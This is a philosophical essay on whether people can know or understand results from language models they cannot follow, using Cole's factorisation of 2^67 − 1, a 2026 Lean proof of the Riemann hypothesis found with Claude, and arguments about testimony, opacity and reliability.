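# Whose understanding counts when people rely on language models

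## What separates knowing that something is true from understanding it?

Language models are AI systems trained on text that answer in words, computer code or formal proofs. People increasingly use them for work they could not do themselves, so an answer can be correct and still make no sense to the person who asked for it. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, had terms for this situation long before language models existed. Those terms start from the observation that a person can know that something is true without understanding why.

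Anyone who multiplies 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 with pencil and paper will get 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2^67 − 1, and so confirm that this number is not prime. They will know this on about as good grounds as anyone has for knowing anything, but they will have learned nothing about how the two factors were found.

The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole found the factors of 2^67 − 1. In *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, Cole (1903) describes first searching through sixteen million natural numbers without success. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, *a*² − *b*², because any such expression factors into (*a* − *b*) × (*a* + *b*). The hard part is finding *a*. Cole worked out which remainders *a* could leave when divided by various small numbers, and one combination of those remainders meant that *a* had the form 1,323,536,760*n* + 1,160,932,384.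 He tested values of *n* against a few more primes, which left *n* = 287. So *a* is 381,015,982,504, and the factors follow from that.

None of this is visible in the product. Eric Temple Bell, a mathematician and popular historian, told a story in which Cole walked to the blackboard at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, did the two calculations without a word and sat down to applause. Corry warns in *Hunting Prime Numbers* that historians distrust most of Bell's stories, and Cole's printed paper certainly contains much more than the two calculations. If the story is true, the audience saw a complete proof that the number is composite (not prime) but went home with no idea how to factor the next one.

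### Knowledge, testimony and dependence

Philosophers still argue about the exact definition of knowledge, but a workable one is that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and their grounds are good enough that they aren't right by accident. Learning by testimony means learning that something is true because a source says so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells another something, in or out of court.

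In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents that implied Cole's number, 2^67 − 1, was prime. Much later, the mathematician Édouard Lucas announced that calculations indicated that both 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were composite. He was right about 2^67 − 1, but 2^89 − 1 is prime. A reader who took both claims on Lucas's word therefore had one true belief and one false one, and couldn't tell from his testimony which was which. Cole's factors removed the need to rely on testimony about 2^67 − 1, because anyone can multiply them to check that it is composite.

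*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needs its carburetor rebuilt. Hardwig could imagine looking into any one of these, but life is too short to look into them all. Epistemic dependence is holding a belief based on reasons that someone else has and you do not.

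Hardwig argues that a layperson with no evidence for a claim is rational to believe it if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if the layperson has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, and cannot judge or even follow the expert's evidence. Hardwig, who struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, gives relativity as an example. Calling such beliefs irrational seems worse, because people would then become less rational as their society learned more, since more of their beliefs would rest on evidence they had never seen.

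B's reasons are unusual, though, because they concern A's competence and inquiry. In Hardwig's view, they add nothing to the case for the claim itself, which is as strong after B hears about A as it was before. One could object that B's reasons are still a kind of evidence for the claim. Hardwig concedes in a footnote that this depends on what "evidence" means, but says that most of the argument requires only that B's reasons depend on A's. Hardwig concludes that a chain of people vouching for other people must end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig was thinking of human experts. If the chain ends with a language model, it is not obvious that anyone has the evidence. Whether that matters depends partly on whether one accepts reliabilism, the view that a dependable process can justify a belief even if the believer cannot say why.

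### What understanding adds

Understanding something means grasping why it is so, and people show that they understand by explaining it, applying it to new cases and saying what would change it. Philosophers also use the word for other states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates understanding why from "objectual" understanding, which is understanding of a whole subject, such as politics. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* defends a third, practical kind that consists in learned skill. A radiologist who reliably spots tumours in X-rays has some of it, even if they can't explain their method. Understanding why is the kind most directly in question when a machine delivers a finding.

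The philosopher Alison Hills has set out what it involves as a list of abilities. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, illustrates part of Hills's account with a window that a heavy brick has shattered, and the example will stretch to the whole list. Someone who understands why the window broke can, in the right circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it broke;
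2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that the window probably broke, on hearing that a heavy brick hit it;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, for instance that a drop of rain would have left the glass whole;
5. give the brick as the explanation, on hearing that the window broke;
6. find the right explanation in a similar case, such as a cracked windscreen behind a gravel lorry.

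Someone who has only multiplied Cole's factors can do some of this. They can explain that 2^67 − 1 is composite because those two numbers divide it. But they have no way to approach a new case such as 2^257 − 1, which Mersenne also wrongly took for a prime, while a reader who has followed Cole's paper at least has a method to try.

Understanding also comes in degrees, while knowledge is usually thought not to. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it. In a classroom, that counts as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun. In an astrophysics seminar it would not, because the standard is higher, even though the child's grasp of physics is the same. So it rarely helps to ask whether a person understands a result without saying how much understanding the situation requires.

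### Whether telling is enough

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski writes, "Knowledge can be acquired by testimony, whereas understanding cannot be." Zagzebski allows that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions in which a student comes to understand, but the student still has to do the understanding. Hills largely agrees. Duncan Pritchard gives an example that fits this view. Faulty wiring burns down a house, and a parent tells a young child that the wiring was the cause. The child now knows that faulty wiring caused the fire but has no idea how wiring could cause one.

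Philosophers give several reasons why being told something is not normally enough to understand it. Grimm traces one to Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, who held that understanding means seeing how things connect, and that nobody can see a connection on someone else's behalf. A pupil can know on a teacher's word that certain lines prove a theorem and still not see how they prove it. Hills argues that if understanding is an ability, hearing the right sentences will not normally produce it, just as hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook. Pritchard adds that understanding is an intellectual achievement, whereas merely accepting someone's word is not.

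Against this, Grimm describes standing on a platform at Paddington when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed the train. Everyone there understood at once, from being told, why the train was late. Such exchanges are common, as when someone asks why a dish is so spicy and hears that the cook put jalapeños in the pot. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, objects that accepting testimony can be hard work too. The hearer must have the concepts, interpret what the speaker meant, and do something to judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere. Hazlett also doubts the wiring case, and thinks such a person could just as naturally say that they understand why the house burned down but don't really get how the fire started.

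These objections succeed against the claim that telling can never pass on understanding. They do less damage to the weaker claim that telling passes on less understanding the further the subject is from what the hearer already grasps. The announcement at Paddington worked because everyone on the platform already knew how a sick passenger disrupts a timetable and needed only one more sentence, whereas the child lacks nearly all the relevant background. Grimm also holds that hearers take up understanding easily only when they are ready for it, and that no amount of coaxing can guarantee that another person sees the connection. Hazlett explicitly sets mathematical understanding aside. The language model outputs that cause trouble are those far from what their readers already grasp.

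### Opacity, and three ways of being out of reach

A layperson can at least ask an expert for reasons, but computers add a further obstacle to understanding. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are in practice too fast and intricate for people to retrace or make sense of, even as a team. Language models also fit the description, since neither users nor engineers can survey, in real time, the steps that lead to a model's output, as *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social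 Externalities of LLMs* (2026), on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out.

A process is opaque when its users cannot survey or follow its relevant steps. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, notes that ordinary opacity can go away as a person learns more, while essential opacity cannot fall below a limit set by the person's own capacities. San Pedro also stresses that opacity belongs to processes, not to equations or theorems in themselves. An opaque process can therefore have a clear result. If a language model printed Cole's two factors after a computation that nobody could trace, a schoolchild could still check them.

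*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites a list of three sources of opacity: the scale and complexity of a system, the technical illiteracy of its users, and corporate or state secrecy. These explain why people cannot see into a process, but a person can also fail to understand an output that is in full view.

Sometimes a person can't follow a calculation because it is too long. In 1932 the number theorist Derrick Lehmer built a photoelectric machine that found the factors of 2^93 − 1 in several minutes by trying a formula on ten million candidates. Corry reports Lehmer's estimate that a person would need at least six minutes for each trial, or about three hundred years of ten-hour days for all of them. The person could do any single trial, and in principle could follow the whole calculation given enough time, but past a certain length nobody has enough time.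 A team can share the work, but then no one member has followed all of it.

A person may also fail to understand an output because it uses ideas they don't know. They can study those ideas, given enough talent and time, though Hardwig's experience with calculus suggests that some people will never have enough of either. Somebody must also have put the ideas into a form that others can learn from, so when the ideas are new to everyone, experts have to work them out first.

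In the remaining case, the output comes with no reasons at all. Lucas's verdict on 2^67 − 1 was like this for anyone who had only the announcement. Even the method behind it, as Cole points out, can show whether a number is prime without giving any means of finding its factors. Studying the announcement for longer would not have helped, because it contained nothing more to study. Someone has to do research to find the reasons, as Cole did.

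One output can fail a person in several of these ways at once. It can also fully justify one claim while giving no reasons for another. Cole's factors, for example, prove that the number is composite but don't show how to find factors.

### Formal proofs and the grounds for reliance

A formal proof includes the steps that an ordinary mathematical proof leaves for its readers to fill in. Its author, human or machine, writes the theorem and the argument in an artificial language, and each step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules. A program called a proof checker tests each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Lean is the most widely used language and program for this, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. The checking is mechanical and requires no grasp of what the theorem is about. In Lean, a proof that 2^67 − 1 is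 composite can consist of little more than Cole's factors and an instruction to multiply them. If the checker accepts a proof, then the theorem, exactly as written, follows from the axioms, barring a fault in the checker. Someone still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to find out whether they mean what people take them to mean. The checker's acceptance also doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

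A person can be lost in a proof and still be well informed about why to trust it. Understanding an output means grasping why it is true, whereas understanding the grounds for relying on it means grasping what makes it trustworthy, including where it came from, how reliable that source has been, and what checks it has passed. Wei draws a similar distinction. Asking why the Earth orbits the Sun is a request for an explanation in terms of gravity, but asking why somebody *knows* that it does is normally a request for that person's evidence. An answer to one question may not help with the other.

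A user who cannot follow a line of a long formal proof may still know what Lean does, have read the theorem's statement carefully and know which axioms the proof rests on. This user can explain why the result deserves trust and what would undermine that trust, such as a bug in the checker or a definition that fails to capture the intended idea. These are the abilities Hills lists, applied to the grounds for believing the theorem instead of to the theorem itself. Someone who has only read in a newspaper that a computer checked the proof can do much less of this, because they accept even the grounds on testimony. The difference is barely noticeable for a schoolbook sum but hard to ignore when a formal proof is too long for anyone to read.

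People can have good grounds for trusting an output without understanding it or the process that produced it. They trusted microscopes before they could explain how microscopes work. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may rely on opaque machine-learning methods to reconstruct images of black holes, provided that other methods independently check the results, and that in such settings there is little need to make the methods interpretable. They are much less comfortable with simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, because the opacity there reflects gaps in the modellers' own understanding of their models. A machine-learning method that depended on those simulations would have the same problem.

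## What did anyone know when the Riemann hypothesis was proved in code nobody had read?

In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they had excellent reasons to trust but none of them could explain. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, in 1859, and many people regarded it as the central problem of number theory.

Primes get rarer among larger numbers, and a smooth formula predicts roughly how many there are up to any point. Up to ten billion, it predicts about 455,055,615 primes, only about 3,100 more than the actual 455,052,511. The Riemann hypothesis means that the primes never differ too much from this pattern, as Yates explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). More precisely, the error grows hardly any faster than the square root of the number you count up to. For ten billion, that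 square root is 100,000.

The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. For a complex number *s* with real part greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and it extends in exactly one smooth way to every other *s* except 1. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The 1/2 corresponds to the square root in the bound on how far the prime count strays from its predicted value, and a zero with a larger real part would allow larger errors. An online database holds more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, according to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), and all of them have real part 1/2. That was impressive evidence, but there are infinitely many zeros, and a single nontrivial one with a different real part would have disproved the hypothesis.

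### A proof without a paper

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. He had found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and there was no paper. The archive contains 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code. One file states the theorems, and a second proves them by citing results from the other 175,185. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that determine how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

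Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the archive has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He knew the idea he had started from, but he had little command of automorphic forms (functions with a great many symmetries) on large symmetry groups, which the finished proof relies on heavily. He released only the Lean code because he thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. So Alpöge himself was epistemically dependent for parts of the proof, and no other person had the reasons he lacked.

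By that evening, Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had logged in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every module compiled without errors and that two independently written proof checkers accepted the full proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof's correctness in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that it proves the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Maier notes that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that Alpöge rejected the cynical reading of the timing. His motives have little bearing on whether the theorem is true, since dozens of people had compiled the code themselves.

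Knowing that the theorem is true was immediately useful. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", as Yates points out, and they could now delete the "if" from all of them without understanding a line of the proof. They could do much less about the question of why it holds. On 22 November, Maier wrote, nobody could explain the proof from end to end, and that included Alpöge. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal proof, told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." (McBurnett (2026) quotes the remark in *After the heroes*.)

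Another attempt to prove the same hypothesis had appeared on 20 November, the day of Alpöge's announcement. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, an expert, had already spent months on it. About eight hours later, Vakil added a note that readers had used AI models to find problems in the argument. Being able to read Masullo's draft didn't tell experts whether it was right, whereas they knew Alpöge's proof was right even though almost nobody knew how it went.

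Many readers also mistakenly thought that Alpöge's proof was 250,000 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, gave that as its length and called it "hardly elegant", and the mathematician Thomas Bloom said that the page count surprised him more than the claim did. The figure comes from a joking footnote. Alpöge had Claude write the argument out in prose for his own amusement, and the result passed 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. He never published it, and its length is a poor guide to how long a written proof has to be, since one of about 700 pages existed by the end of November.

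### Shortening and mapping the code

The first aids for reading the code were maps of it. A GitHub user called jae-63 wrote a blueprint that matches the steps in Alpöge's timeline of the discovery to places in the code. The treemap's creator used the blueprint to highlight those steps, graded each match from clear to weak, and warned that the blueprint was one reader's interpretation, made by searching for names and reading parts of the code.

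Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* sorts the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, and 29% of its links (one step using another) join two different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five proofs. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Zador is not a mathematician and produced the map automatically from file names and the names of results. But the general picture agrees with specialists' first impressions. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. As far as anyone can yet tell, the ideas are mostly not new. But hardly anyone knows all of them, and nobody had seen them put together like this.

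Names in code can also mislead. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the archive, examines a manuscript in which J. L. Nielsen argued that the proof was invalid because some of its geometric conditions were trivially true. A trivially true condition is still true, so it cannot make a theorem false once a checker has confirmed that the theorem follows. But the step may do less than its name suggests, which is a problem for anyone trying to learn the argument from the names.

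The proof's length was much easier to deal with than its ideas. On 25 November Luke Sernau released a version that proves the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code. Six proof checkers had accepted it by the next day. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, written by a forensic psychiatrist who describes himself as an outsider, says this version is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which compares three versions of the code, quotes Sernau describing his work as "a rewriting" of Alpöge's proof, made with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude. Sernau also prepared a longer edition for people to read.

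Even 76,000 lines of Lean are not an explanation. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page working guide to the case of the zeta function. According to Fukui, the guide reduces the proof's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. AI agents produced a unit-by-unit reading of Sernau's compact edition, which no human had refereed when Fukui wrote. On 24 November, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project (an open online collaboration) whose goals include a human-readable proof.

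Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared sooner than one might have expected. It follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on the published mathematical literature, not on the Lean code. On 29 November, Liu and AxiomMath, a company that builds AI for mathematics, separately released proofs that extend the hypothesis to the zeta functions of two further families of number systems. The two proofs share a basic strategy but differ in the details. Applying an explanation to new cases is part of understanding it, so these extensions look like a sign that somebody understood the strategy. The sign is weaker than it would once have been, because a language model can now do part of that work. Liu credits Claude and OpenAI's Codex with help in drafting, reasoning and auditing the written proof for Dirichlet L-functions.

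Liu's proof also needs readers, because Lean checks only the code, and a person or model can make mistakes when turning it into prose. Liu thanks one reader, Kaiwen Jin, for pointing out an error. In the opposite direction, Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two did not match.

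### How the argument works

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. The polynomial (*t* − 1)³ vanishes three times over at *t* = 1, and a nonzero polynomial of degree *D* can vanish at most *D* times, counting these repetitions. If it vanishes *m* times over at each of *N* points, then *mN* ≤ *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*. Stepanov's method shows that an equation has few solutions by finding a polynomial of modest degree that vanishes many times over at each of them.

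It isn't obvious what "vanishing many times over" could mean for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge found an analogy in a simpler setting and steered the work towards it. By his account, Claude made the decisive choice when it proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts whose length is about the square root of the length of the prime sum under study. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another with a different group of symmetries.

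The last of the six parts in Liu's outline turns the hypothesis into a question about size. Liu takes a weighted sum over some of the primes up to *x*, chosen with the help of an auxiliary prime *d*, and subtracts the expected value to get a remainder. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would force the remainder above *x*^(−1/2 + δ), for some small positive δ, at arbitrarily large values of *x*. So it is enough to show that the remainder stays below a constant times that quantity, however small δ is. The auxiliary prime brings in its own L-functions, whose zeros could mask the zeta zero, so Liu has to choose a *d* for which this does not happen.

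The rest of the proof bounds the remainder by estimating a volume in two ways. In a small example, two arrows run from the origin of a grid to grid points, along different lines. The area of the parallelogram they span is a nonzero whole number, so it is at least 1. The area is also at most the product of the arrows' lengths, so the arrows can't both be very short.

In the proof, automorphic forms take the place of the arrows, in a space with a huge number of dimensions, and Alpöge's construction ties their lengths to the primes. The larger the remainder, the shorter the vectors. But arithmetic puts a floor under the volume, just as it did for the parallelogram, so the remainder can't be too large. In Liu's notation, slightly simplified, the two estimates combine to give

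*D*(*A* − 3*L*) ≤ *n*(*A* − *mR* + *L*) + 2*DI*

Here *D* is the dimension of the space and *n* is the number of vectors, which is very nearly *D*. *A* is a common scale, *m* is the length of the chain of theta lifts, *R* is a rescaled version of the remainder, and *L* and *I* are error terms. If *n* is set equal to *D*, everything divides by *D*, the *A*s cancel, and what remains is

*mR* ≤ 4*L* + 2*I*

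This has the same form as Stepanov's *mN* ≤ *D*. The bound on the remainder is an error divided by *m*, so a longer chain gives a better bound. Liu takes *m* to be the first power of two that is at least √*x*. After undoing the rescaling, dividing by √*x* gives the exponent −1/2, apart from an arbitrarily small loss, so the 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis comes from the length of the chain.

A reader who has followed this much can describe the strategy but does not yet understand the proof. For example, they can't say what goes wrong if the chain is made even longer. Something must, because the zeros with real part 1/2 already make the remainder as large as about *x*^(−1/2), and no correct argument can prove a smaller bound. Either the errors grow or the construction breaks, but the inequality doesn't show which, because everything difficult is hidden in *L*, *I* and the claim that the vectors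 exist.

### Which parts people can explain

A specialist can read the analytic end of the proof, explain it to a colleague and argue about it. It takes Liu about seven pages. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a bound on a similar prime sum. Holtz needs the bound only as an average over the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and shows that this sparse sample still detects any zero with real part greater than 1/2. A standard tool called a large sieve supplies an auxiliary prime that does not hide the zero.

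For the middle of the proof, the best reason to believe the result is still that Lean accepted it. Liu's first two parts set up the family of automorphic forms and show that enough of the vectors are independent. The next three, which prove the upper and lower bounds on the volume, run to more than 400 pages. They use long comparisons of integrals, along with Galois representations and Selmer groups, which number theorists use to study symmetries among the solutions of polynomial equations. Rubinstein's thirteen unproved hypotheses concern the central inequality that this work has to establish. Holtz rewrites the remaining arithmetic estimate in a cleaner form but says that the paper does not derive the bound it needs. Liu gives reasons why the result is true, but other specialists will have to work through them before anyone can say how good they are.

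Many specialists want to understand the proof. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of the Cambridge mathematics department to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A lecture can explain the proof's strategy, but it can hardly cover 400 pages of estimates.

The table sets out who was in a position to do what during those two weeks.

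| Date in 2026 | Who knew that the result was true | Who could describe the strategy | Who could explain every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge, and by evening people such as Sutherland who had run independent checks | Alpöge, in outline | Nobody |
| 21–22 November | Also anyone who took the word of the Lean and Mathlib communities | Alpöge, and perhaps a few experts who could decode his note | Nobody, according to Maier |
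| 23–30 November | As before | Also Rubinstein, Liu and others working through the code | Possibly Liu, whose text covers every step but who wrote it with AI help |
| 1–2 December | As before | Also Thorne and Holtz, and people who had learned it from them | Still unclear; Holtz leaves one arithmetic bound underived |

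## Can people know something from a system whose reasoning they cannot follow?

Many people came to believe the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 because a program had accepted a proof they couldn't follow. It seems natural to say they knew it was true, though philosophers disagree about what would make this knowledge, and some think these people lacked something important. The question is harder for outputs that no program can check, such as a medical diagnosis or a forecast, because a person then has little to go on except how often the system has been right before.

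### Knowledge from a reliable process

The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed reliabilism. On this view, people can know that a bus is coming by looking down the road, because eyesight is usually right, even if they have no idea how their eyes work. But one success doesn't make a process reliable. In Goldman's example, an unreliable espresso machine can make a good cup by luck, but a reliable one that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow.

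Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to survey. They argue that researchers may believe a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Unlike Goldman, they also want researchers to have reasons for trusting the tests that show the simulation is reliable. Their example is Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods segregate into groups. If the simulation starts from a random arrangement and the random-number program is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the code is. So researchers need grounds for trusting the random-number program, and then grounds for trusting those grounds. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

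They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness.** Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. One team compared a simulation of individual people in Italy during a flu-like epidemic with another that tracked whole populations linked by travel.
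- **History.** The method has a record of successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Some ways of checking a simulation work poorly for language models. A simulation can be compared with its equations, but nobody has written equations that the right answer to an arbitrary question must satisfy. Agreement between several language models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same mistakes. That mostly leaves checking a model's answers and keeping a record of the results.

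Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, doubts that this is enough for science. On the standard view, scientists who depend on each other's work need to trust one another, and such trust makes sense only between agents who can answer for what they do. If a system is inherently opaque, no researcher can answer for everything that went into its results. Ortmann, in *Of opaque oracles*, replies with a counterexample, AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on it without trusting it, as long as tests have convincingly shown that it is reliable for their purpose and the researchers who ran those tests are trustworthy.

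*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also takes AlphaFold's predictions to be scientific knowledge, and gives up the principle that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. Duede, a philosopher of science, agrees that scientists can have good reasons to trust deep-learning models, but thinks the basis for this trust is philosophically new. Peters answers Koskinen more directly in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), arguing that developers can be responsible for what their opaque systems produce, and that scientists who generalise from observations always risk being wrong, with or without AI. That is true, but a risk of error is much easier to accept when you know roughly how large it is.

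### What a perfect record shows

Suppose someone checks 300 of a language model's answers and finds no errors. If the model gets a proportion *p* of such questions wrong, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)^300.

| True error rate | Chance of 300 correct answers out of 300 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.23% |

A model with a 2% error rate could produce this record, but only with a lot of luck. The usual convention is to reject any error rate that would give such a good record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^300 equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%.

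This is good evidence, and a person with it can reasonably accept the model's next answer, provided that the next question is like the 300 already tested. The calculation assumes that the tested questions are a random sample of those the person will ask. Durán and Formanek make the same assumption when they say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in "a similar situation".

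Suppose that the model gets 0.1% of routine questions wrong but 30% of hard ones, and that all 300 test questions were routine. The model would have a 74% chance of answering them all correctly. The bound of 1% is correct for routine questions, but a user who applies it to hard ones will underestimate the error rate by a factor of at least 30. The test gives no bound for hard questions because it included none. If six of the 300 questions had been hard, and the model had answered all six correctly, the same formula would give an upper bound of 39% for hard questions.

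Testing the model on 300 hard questions works if specialists can answer each one by spending a week on it. But people most want a superhuman system for questions that no human can answer, and there may be nothing to check those answers against. AlphaFold2 is a favourable case for Ortmann because laboratories can determine a protein's structure by experiment, whether or not anyone understands how the system predicted it. Forecasters can also check predictions by waiting to see what happens. But nobody can look up the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so a model's record on solved problems is a poor guide to how it will do on open ones, unless those are no harder.

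The calculation also assumes that the checkers catch every mistake. If they catch only one in ten, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 10%. Checkers probably miss more mistakes in harder material, especially if the mistakes are well written. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI-generated arguments "will always look convincing", even when they are wrong.

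OpenAI's results in 2025 and early 2026 illustrate the problem, though imperfectly. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that in July 2025 one of the company's models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In early 2026 the company attempted ten research problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues thought six of the solutions had "a high chance of being correct", but Scientific American soon reported that mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. The olympiad score was not perfect either, and the company may have used different models for the two sets of problems. By September an OpenAI system had also settled the much harder Navier–Stokes problem. Still, anyone who had judged the early 2026 solutions by the olympiad score would have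 trusted them too much.

### Can a model give its word?

People often accept an expert's word on a hard question without seeing a record of the expert's earlier answers. This can be sensible, partly because experts have something to lose. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an online essay, requires anyone who publicly asserts a claim to stake some reputation on it. *AI assertion* similarly holds that a system can assert something only if the people it deals with can sanction it, and it adds that the system must produce outputs whose function is to describe.

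*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) builds on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action, so only an agent with moral responsibility can do it. Sparrow et al. argue that if nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs, those outputs cannot serve as reasons for belief in the way that testimony does. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) grants that language models are very sensitive to the norms of conversation, but thinks that they bear no responsibility under those norms. Leighton also warns that confusing this sensitivity with responsibility could let companies avoid answering for the harm their systems do.

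A model's answers come from testimony, since people wrote most of the text it learned from. But according to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". This origin in testimony supports an answer only if corrections survive training. If thousands of web pages repeat a mistake and one careful page corrects it, a model that learned from all of them may well repeat the mistake.

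*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is mainly about models' reports of their own inner states, argues instead that people who use AI outputs as evidence have already granted them some standing and should be consistent about it. People do challenge a model's claims and adjust their trust based on its record, but they also calibrate thermometers without treating the readings as testimony.

People can learn the temperature from a thermometer, which asserts nothing, so whether a model's answers count as testimony matters less than one might expect. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) holds that only a cooperative speaker can make assertions, but allows that AI systems might transmit knowledge in a different way. If a model's answers are not testimony, people can still know things from them, but they need a relevant track record or some other check and can't rely on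 the model's reputation instead.

A person or company can accept some of the missing responsibility for a model's answers. But *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) points out that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't provide grounds for believing it. A company that promised to compensate customers for every wrong answer would have a strong incentive to test its model, but on questions the company can't check, the promise adds little reason to believe any particular answer. Human reputations have the same limit. Lucas was wrong about 2^89 − 1 even though he had a reputation to protect.

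### The four-colour theorem

People can check the answer itself instead of relying on a record. If the check is too long for them, they can have a computer do it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a computer check gives people the same kind of knowledge as an ordinary proof.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that replacing any of these arrangements with something simpler would give a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

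Appel and Haken later wrote that mathematicians who hadn't followed the work leading up to their proof of the four-color theorem were "rather dismayed" by its use of computers. Appel recalled that when Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley in 1977, listeners over forty could not believe that a computer proof was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

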